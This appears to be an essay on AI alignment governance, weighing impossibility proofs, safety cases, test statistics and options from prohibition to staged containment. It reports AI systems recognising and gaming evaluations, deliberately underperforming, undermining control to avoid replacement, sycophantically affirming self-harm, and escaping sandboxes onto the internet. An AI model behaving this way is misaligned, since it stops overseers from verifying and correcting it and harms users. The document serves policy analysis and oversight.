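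The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker for all programs, while a regulator needs to know about one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable, and engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct.

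Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Verifying it would then amount to verifying every program. They reject a restricted system because a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and a fully general programming language. CSER responds that developers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary either. This seems right as far as the theorem goes, because the owner of an ordinary office computer can decide which programs it may run, even though it can run any program that fits in its memory.

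The paper's concession that approximate methods may work matters more for a treaty. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that, in the best case, the checker would have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also accept a chance of error. In an early version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues observed that people use smartphones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubted that this practical confidence would carry over to superintelligence, but acknowledged that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

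Alfonseca offered only an analogy for AGI. In an interview reported by Yuan (2021), he said that AGI would be equivalent to human beings and asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but societies let people work in hospitals and banks without that level of control. They restrict what any one person can do and watch the most sensitive jobs more closely.

#### Building a system that inspectors can check

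Because nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, Melo and colleagues advise developers to start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also require the system to stop after a finite number of steps, because a checker cannot judge the output of a program that never finishes. A simple neural network with a fixed-length input meets this requirement, and in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But even a 300-bit input, which is fewer than 40 ordinary characters, has 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible values, too many for any computer to test.

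Their more practical suggestion is a filter, a second program that judges every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter blocks every output that meets its definition of "unacceptable", but writing that definition is the outer alignment problem again. It also judges one output at a time, and an agent, meaning a system that acts repeatedly toward a goal, may take a hundred acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result. The agent may also never stop, so they propose a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. This makes alignment checkable in principle, but the agent can still do harm before it stops. The title of the peer-reviewed version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is therefore stronger than the argument supports.

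#### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, although the computation could take impractically long. He argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system with a valid safety certificate today, whether it will remain safe after it next modifies itself. He also argues that a supervising AI would not help, because it would have to be a general AI itself to audit one, and would then need its own supervisor.

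The Cambridge objection applies here too. The theorem covers every possible way a system could modify itself, but a developer could allow only changes that each come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would call that a sacrifice, because a system under such limits loses some generality, speed or precision. Whether an AGI can have a lasting certificate therefore depends partly on how much freedom a system must have to count as AGI.

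A treaty should make each certificate apply to one version of a system and lapse when the system changes. The Millennium Project's definition requires AGI to edit its own code. If such a system changed itself every day and certification took a month, it could never legally run. The parties would have to stop it from editing itself, allow only kinds of edits they had approved in advance, or accept that they were licensing versions nobody had examined.

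Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also claim to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose making use of misalignment by having many AI agents with different aims keep each other in check, so that none could dominate. They ran ten ethical debates among chatbots in two set-ups and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set-up, a human tried to provoke commercial models into changing their opinions, mostly without success. In the other, two openly available models played the provocateur, and the other open models changed their opinions far more often. They see this variety as a source of resilience. It could equally be a weakness, since an agent that a provocateur can easily win over is poorly suited to keeping others in check. A debate among chatbots also provides little evidence about whether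 rival agents would restrain one that controlled money or weapons.

Clear definitions remove some of the disagreement. The Millennium Project's definition of ASI rules out human control, so no experiment could show that control is possible. Alfonseca and colleagues include the ability to run any program in their definition of a superintelligent machine, and most of their conclusion follows from that. A drafter who asks whether people can align "superintelligence" in either sense has already assumed part of the answer. A better question is whether people can reliably direct a system far more capable than they are, since that leaves both answers open.

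### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 have found

If mathematics doesn't settle whether alignment can be achieved, the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, reviews research published before December 2025. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, though they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Bengio and colleagues repeated that judgment in July 2026. Neither assessment covers GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

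Some evidence is encouraging. Attacks that trick models into producing harmful output have become more difficult, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers can make any system more robust by layering several safeguards. Researchers have also begun to measure some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, such as copying oneself or resisting shutdown, instead of relying only on imagined scenarios. Bengio and colleagues think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods of training, testing and monitoring. This suggests that companies are not making full use of methods that work, which supports Goertzel's view that institutions are a large part of the problem. A treaty could therefore reduce harm by making developers use these existing methods.

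People still get around AI safeguards. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safety measures of 19 AI systems already in use. In some experimental scenarios, AI systems have also used their limited abilities to undermine human control, for instance to avoid being replaced by another model. Researchers design these scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

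Tests also miss ordinary faults. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. It went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Nothing in this case suggests that the model hid anything. Altman's trial-and-error approach depends on catching such faults while they are small, and in this case the harm fell on users.

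The most serious finding for anyone who wants to certify AI is that the tests may be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs described the situation as an apparent test so often that Apollo declined to treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. Apollo therefore could not determine from its tests whether the model was aligned or misaligned.

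The model's output at least showed that it suspected a test. A system that recognised tests without mentioning it would have a cleaner record but deserve less trust. Evaluators can remove clues that reveal a test, monitor for suspicious behaviour during the test, or design tests that are harder to exploit. How well future models will recognise well-designed tests is unknown.

Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, which at least begins to put Kurzweil's proposal into practice. This may be unavoidable, since people cannot read everything these systems produce. But Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If the overseer and the system it oversees come from the same developer and had similar training, they may share blind spots, in which case the overseer's approval adds little assurance.

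The evidence shows that, as of 2026, nobody can verify alignment in a frontier system with high confidence. It does not show that alignment is impossible, and it is consistent with researchers solving the problem in five years or never. An agreement drafted now therefore needs a rule for systems whose safety is unproven, because unproven safety is the normal case.

### Who has to prove what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The burden of proof determines who bears the consequences of this uncertainty. Gaps in the science are a reason to allow a system if regulators have to prove it is dangerous, but a reason to wait if developers have to prove it is safe.

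The practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is strong. They have the model, the training records and the staff who built it, and they have commercial reasons to keep much of this to themselves. An outsider who must prove danger has to find the evidence in files that the developer controls. The opposing argument is that proof is expensive. A company that spends €2 billion on a training run can easily absorb a rule that costs €20 million per system, but the same rule would shut out a university. The sequence of triggers described earlier helps because officials would have to show a reason to intervene until a system crossed a threshold for dangerous skills, autonomy or AI research, and only then would the developer have to show that the system is safe.

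The amount of proof required should depend on how much harm a failure could do. Suppose that approving a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and approving a dangerous one does harm of 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, approval is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 1,000, so *p* must be below about 0.1%. If the harm is only 10, the limit is about 9%.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 systems submitted are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of these and passes all the safe ones. The 92 systems that pass include 2 dangerous ones, or 2.2%. That rate is low enough when the harm from the worst failure is 10, but more than 20 times too high when the harm is 1,000. To meet the stricter limit, the test would have to catch about 99% of the dangerous systems. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and people will disagree about them. Still, a single standard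 for every system, such as "adequate evidence of safety", is too strict for some and far too weak for others.

Who judges a system matters as much as the standard it is judged against. A developer that judges its own system can let a deadline influence the result. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again. A government institute may favor a national champion, and foreign experts may learn secrets that would benefit companies in their own countries. The last problem has a partial technical solution. Bengio and colleagues describe test facilities in which evaluators cannot access the model's parameters directly and developers cannot see which tests the evaluators run. They think such facilities are feasible, although few exist, and note that researchers widely agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny.

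It also helps to separate the roles. The developer argues that its system is safe, a team paid from a common fund looks for flaws in the argument, and a third party decides whether the argument holds. If the team had to persuade the developer of every flaw it found, the developer could block a failing verdict by refusing to agree.

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Developers often support a claim of safety with a large number of tests. Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Statisticians call the general version the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without failure.

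If tests show only that a system's failure rate is below 0.03%, a system that does a million tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a wrong date in a letter, but not if it is help with a pathogen. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure, and to lower it to one in ten years, about 11 billion. People cannot check the results of so many trials, so the developer would have to use AI to grade them and would then need evidence that the grader was reliable.

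The rule also works only if the trials resemble the tasks the system will face in use and somebody notices each failure. GPT-4o's sycophancy shows how both conditions can fail. A test set may include few conversations with distressed users, and an evaluator looking for rudeness may count flattery as a success.

Evaluation awareness violates the first condition. Suppose the system recognises 99% of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 100 trials resemble real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. At a million tasks a day, the same record of no failures is now consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day. If the system recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about its behaviour in real use, where the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. Running more tests that the system recognises would not lower that limit.

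The developer usually cannot calculate how far the limit has moved, because nobody knows what share of the tests the system recognised. Counting how often the system mentions a test gives, at best, a minimum for that share. For the gravest risks, a clean test record can therefore be only part of the argument for safety.

### What a safety case contains

AI researchers have begun to adapt methods that engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to combine different kinds of evidence. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The developer presents it, and others can challenge it. Bengio and colleagues want a safety case to model the risks, state its assumptions and cover the system's whole life, including how the safeguards interact with each other and with the outside world.

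A company that wants to use a powerful model for drug research inside its own data centre might claim that the chance of the model copying itself to an outside computer is below one in 100,000 a year. It can argue for this in three main ways, by showing that the model lacks the skills to do it, that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Only the third argument requires alignment. Tests of the model's skills and attacks on the safeguards can support the first two, although a model that deliberately underperforms can make the skill tests unreliable. An argument based on lack of skill also will not hold for long, because developers keep making models more capable.

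*Alignment is not enough* distinguishes between a future method that might align any model, however capable, and a certificate that holds only up to a certain level of capability. The limited certificate depends on the model being unable to do certain things and on the developer having measures to keep it that way. The essay considers this kind more plausible but points out that competition undermines it. A rival can take the certified model's design, push it past the limit to win customers, and keep advertising the original safety method. A certificate should therefore state the version it covers and the capability level at which it lapses.

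A good safety case for the drug company would include at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the tools it may use and the people who may use it
- the harms considered, including some that only the challengers proposed
- the evidence for each claim, with failed tests as well as successful ones
- the methods that testers used to bring out hidden abilities, such as removing the model's trained refusals
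- the assumptions, each with an event that would show it to be false
- the response if that event occurs, including who can shut the model down and how quickly

The assumptions deserve the most attention, because they can hide a large error. Suppose the company relies on three safeguards, each of which fails in one attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one attempt out of a million (0.01^3). But suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single cause defeats all three, perhaps because the same AI monitors them or the same administrator holds the passwords. The chance of total failure is then about one in 1,000, and making each safeguard more reliable would hardly lower it. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on what the safeguards have in common than on whether each fails once in 100 or once in 200 attempts.

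Safety cases are written by the developer, and a skilled team can write a persuasive document about almost any system. Safety also depends on how a company responds to bad news. If a tester reports worrying behaviour a week before launch, the company can investigate or decide that other things are more urgent. Bengio and colleagues observe that audits of AI companies as organisations are still uncommon. A safety case that leaves out who can delay the launch is incomplete, because that authority is one of the system's safeguards.

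Officials can tell from the record when their standard of proof has become a formality. Every safety case may pass, or fail only on paperwork. Incidents may occur that no safety case had listed as possible. The system in use may differ from the one evaluators examined, because the developer has since added memory or new tools. Thresholds may also change just as systems reach them. Some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing a threshold, according to Bengio and colleagues. A revision can be justified if the old threshold was badly chosen, but the developer should have to argue for it before the system crosses that threshold, and someone else should decide whether to allow the change.

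An agreement also has to state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. By default, developers should not be allowed to run systems above the heavier thresholds outside a secured test facility. If a system were approved automatically whenever the panel missed its deadline for a verdict, the burden of proof would return to the regulator without anyone having voted for that change.

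## Deciding what to do if alignment cannot be shown

Keeping one unproven system inside a secured test facility is workable for a few months, but that rule doesn't settle what happens if every developer's evidence stays inconclusive for ten years, or whether developers may keep training stronger systems in the meantime. The right answer depends on why nobody has shown alignment.

Alignment may be impossible for systems far more capable than people. If so, research would never produce the missing evidence, and a pause "until the problem is solved" would be a permanent ban. The honest response would be to decide never to build such systems and to plan for living without them.

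It may be possible to show alignment even though nobody has managed it yet. In that case, a delay is worth little unless researchers use it to make progress.

A developer may also have aligned its system without being able to prove it to anyone else. Suppose ten companies claim that their systems are aligned and only one is right. A regulator who believes all ten will approve nine dangerous systems, and a regulator who believes none will block the safe one. Regulators need a way to check the claims, which more alignment research wouldn't provide, so funding should go to deeper access for inspectors and to test facilities that protect both sides' secrets.

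The parties can't tell which of these cases they are in, because the impossibility proofs don't settle the matter and a company that has failed has a strong incentive to make the same claims as one that has succeeded. An agreement therefore needs a response that people could accept in all three cases. Governments have five main options, and they can combine several of them.

### Prohibition

A prohibition bans developing systems above some level, with no planned end. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

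The idea reached a wider public on 22 October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

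Two open letters from 2023 were more modest. One only acknowledged that AI might cause extinction, and the other asked for a pause in training, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the new Statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. But the ban would end if two conditions were met, so in practice it is a pause with no set end date.

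The Statement sets no measurable limit, names nobody to judge whether scientists agree, and doesn't explain how to measure public support. A treaty would have to supply these details, and they could determine whether the ban can ever be lifted. If "broad consensus" meant 90% of alignment researchers, and 15% of them believed alignment to be impossible in principle, no evidence could produce the required consensus.

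Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismissed the Statement's proposed ban within days as futile and potentially dangerous. The ban would be dangerous if it stopped only careful developers, and nothing in the Statement prevents that. If it stopped nobody, it would do little harm beyond the wasted effort.

If alignment was achievable after all, a prohibition could do more harm than any other option. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure. He also fears that a tightly enforced global ban would become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere. That would be the right result if alignment was impossible, but a disaster if it was a decade away.

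### A pause with conditions for ending

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft agreement for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. Its predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

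Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors obviously cannot test for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build one, which spares the parties an argument about what the developer intended. These are the limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
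|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Permitted training above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

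The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, the 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone who stayed just within the limit for unmonitored chips could still train a forbidden model, but only very slowly.

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal to train again. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. People could keep using these models, and the coalition's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses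 that need further study.

#### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, which its supporters admit is normally a bad idea. The restriction covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and advances in AI chips and their manufacture. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. The draft includes this restriction because efficiency gains would undermine its limit of 16 chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three, when inspectors would have to look for single machines in people's homes.

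Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. A pause that still allowed research could therefore end with a sudden leap, because developers would apply years of accumulated ideas and better chips all at once. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. Banning the research reduces the overhang but requires governments to monitor scientists as well as computers.

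#### Who can end the halt

The draft agreement has unlimited duration. Conditions for lifting it appear only in the accompanying paper, as suggestions: a strong alignment field with a record of solving problems over years, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each addition is reasonable, but a long list makes it more likely that some condition will always be unmet.

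Under the MIRI rule, amendments need consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could keep the halt in place alone. If each correctly judges whether lifting the halt is safe nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly agree to lift it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of reviews when lifting is unsafe. At least one would wrongly object in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of reviews when lifting is safe. If the halt instead lapsed unless both renewed it, it would end in 19% of reviews when ending it is unsafe, and continue in 1% when ending it is safe. A drafter who fears catastrophe more than delay should therefore prefer the MIRI rule. This calculation assumes honest votes, but a country that was behind in AI might vote to keep the halt for that reason alone.

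#### What the halt would cost if alignment was achievable

The downside of a halt depends mostly on whether researchers can solve alignment without building stronger systems. Bostrom thinks safety work speeds up once the real system exists, because researchers can probe it and use it to help. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point because, once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control every use of it as well as every new training run, which Scher and colleagues consider far more invasive. If Bostrom is right about the research, a halt at 10^24 FLOP would hold back much of the alignment work as well as the danger.

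The draft assumed, as of August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially just by running. That assumption is now weaker. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes tests in which agents built on OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in software. Finding such flaws is different from inventing better AI, but it makes it harder to assume that models already in use are harmless. A halt agreed today would probably need some of the controls on use that the draft tried to avoid.

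Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also accept that it would sacrifice benefits, end the United States' lead and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. To address the lack of political will, they propose working in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information between the United States and China.

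### Limited and non-agentic systems

A government might allow powerful AI but forbid the kind that acts on its own. Bengio's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the best-known version of this idea, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. A doctor could ask it how likely a drug was to damage the liver, but it would not order the drug, run the trial or try to get the drug approved.

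Leaving out a goal may not be enough, because training can produce one by accident. The proposal therefore fixes the training objective in advance, independently of what happens when the system interacts with the world, so the system can't score better by changing the world to suit its answers. It could also restrict people to counterfactual questions about what would happen if nobody read the answer. The system then has nothing to gain by choosing an answer that influences the reader.

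The weak point of limiting a system to answering questions is that a user can make it part of an agent. A short program could ask the system which step would most increase the balance of a bank account, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat the process a thousand times. Rules for limited AI must therefore cover the software around a model and the people who connect it to bank accounts or laboratories. Such use is harder to inspect than a training run, because anyone with access to the model can write such a program in an afternoon.

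Another risk comes from Bengio and his co-authors' proposal to have Scientist AIs help people build superintelligent systems more safely. Scher and colleagues doubt any plan to hand alignment research to AI, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones are more dangerous to create. A non-agentic assistant avoids part of this objection, since it wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone, but its advice could still be wrong or help the wrong people.

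If alignment was achievable, limiting systems in this way would sacrifice less than a ban. People would keep much of the scientific knowledge and lose mainly the labour of agents that can run a project from start to finish. Companies would resist losing that labour because customers pay for finished work. The option looks most attractive if alignment is impossible, since it might provide some of the benefits of AI indefinitely, assuming someone can show that a very capable system has no goals.

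### Staged development with containment

Under this approach, developers keep building stronger systems but at first give each one few users and no open connection to the outside. They widen access only after the system passes tests, and they go back a stage when it fails. Bostrom favours something close to this, under the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI is technically possible, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment.

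Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress, and then diminishing returns. A month of delay would therefore improve safety most if it came soon after the system becomes available. This is a plausible guess about research that nobody has done, and Bostrom presents it as an assumption of his model.

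If alignment is achievable, containment causes only a short delay, perhaps months or a few years. It also suits a developer that has aligned its system but cannot prove it, because each stage gives outsiders more evidence. If alignment is impossible, however, each successful stage leads to a more dangerous system, and containment eventually has to hold one more intelligent than the people who designed it.

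Containment was already unreliable in 2026. When OpenAI tested its own defences, agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for weaknesses and repaired those it found, but the company couldn't know how many it had missed.

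The tests between stages may also be less informative than developers hope, because they work best against obviously bad systems. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three independent tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so the tests would probably catch it. They would be much worse at distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% risk, since those systems would pass all three tests about 51% and 73% of the time, respectively.

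### Continued development with stronger defences

Governments could also leave developers alone and prepare everyone else. Hospitals and power companies would repair their software faster, laboratories would screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and officials would rehearse their response to an AI incident. Societies manage most dangerous technologies this way. This option doesn't delay development, so society would lose the least by choosing it if alignment was achievable. Much of the spending would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI.

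One argument for continuing, from Bostrom, is that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI systems, and more advanced AI could help reduce some of their dangers. Scher and colleagues answer that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defenders win in the end, there may be a period when AI can break into systems that nobody has yet secured.

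That period can last for months, as a recent case shows. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time. Users therefore remained exposed for months after the fix was written, even though it was a simple repair to a single program.

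Strengthening society's defences helps least against misalignment, the failure at issue here. A vaccine programme helps against a terrorist with a chatbot, but a misaligned superintelligence could look for whatever the defenders had overlooked. Defences are worth building alongside every other option, but relying on them alone when alignment is unproven means betting that alignment will turn out to be easy or that the systems will stay weak enough to fight.

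### How long the voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted

Companies can also stop training without waiting for a treaty, as OpenAI did twice within a few weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said that the pause lasted two weeks for one type of training and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

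In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days later, after tightening its security and blocking internet access.

These pauses disprove the claim that no company will ever stop in the middle of a race, but they were very short. Bostrom describes a frontrunner that pauses this way as "burning" its lead, and he estimates that leads at the time were a few months. If OpenAI had been three months ahead, 11 days would have used about an eighth of its lead. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to fall behind.

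Each pause followed a specific security failure, and OpenAI ended the second once it had repaired the flaws it knew about. Such repairs can take days, but nobody expects to solve alignment that quickly, so a pause lasting until alignment is solved would have to be far longer than any a company has tried. The second escape came soon after the first pause, which suggests that two weeks was not enough even for the narrower task of containing models.

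The company decided when to stop and when to start again. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A treaty could improve on this without lengthening the pause, by requiring the developer to announce the conditions for resuming in advance and to let an outsider confirm that it has met them.

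### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows when a pause is worth having. Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that launching a system now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, launching now is worth 0.80. Waiting two years reduces the value of a good outcome by 2%, because people die or go without the benefits in the meantime. If researchers use the time to lower the risk to 15%, waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833. If the risk stays at 20%, waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, which is worse than launching now.

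If there is also a 20% chance that a rival breaks the pause at the start and launches its own system at a 40% risk, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.786. That is below 0.80, even though the researchers did everything they were supposed to do.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Input | Starting value | When waiting beats launching now |
|---|---|---|
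| Risk after two years, with no rival | 15% | Below about 18.4% |
| Cost of the delay, with no rival | 2% | Below about 5.9% |
| Chance that a rival breaks the pause | 20% | Below about 14% |
| Risk of the rival's system | 40% | Below about 33% |
| Risk after two years, with the rival | 15% | Below about 13.3% |

The loss from delay, which people often argue about most, has the least influence here. Once the rival is included, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.12 = 0.80 even if delay caused no loss, the same as launching now. Waiting can be better only if it lowers the risk enough, and that benefit disappears if a rival is too likely to break the pause.

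The example favours launching early because it assumes that doing so removes the rival. Suppose instead that the rival has a 20% chance of launching first whether or not anyone pauses. Launching now is then worth 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76, so waiting, at 0.786, is again the better choice. A reckless rival is a reason not to pause only to the extent that pausing makes the rival more likely to launch first.

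### When to stop waiting

Bostrom makes a similar calculation using life expectancy instead of invented units. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

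This figure comes from ruling out delay. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while the risk falls by a constant percentage each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the yearly chance afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when these effects balance, which happens when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). The table applies this formula to a system that starts with a 20% risk.

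| Yearly fall in risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Waiting times are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. When it improves very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and when it improves very slowly, too many people die during the wait. In the top row, the best choice under the model is to accept a one in five chance of extinction immediately, because safety improves too slowly to justify waiting.

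One input overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the early years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. With that rate in the formula, the best wait grows from about three years to eight and a half in the 20% row, and from nothing to about ten years in the 5% row. These longer waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the advice to launch at once in the top row depends heavily on assuming a constant 2.5% death rate.

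The model also counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Including future generations gives a very different answer, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a delay of a few years would prevent hardly any. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves that analysis for later work. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom apparently commented that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one.

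In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI development and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the older group that, in Bostrom's model, has more to gain from an early launch than the young do. His objection is a reminder that people do not judge the risk of extinction only by its effect on their own life expectancy. The label "full speed ahead" is a little unfair to a paper that often recommends a pause just before deployment, but the paper does recommend moving quickly until then.

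The choice between the two views also affects who should make the decision. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk. A company head who hopes to live for centuries might therefore launch at a risk far too high for humanity as a whole, even without being wrong about the facts.

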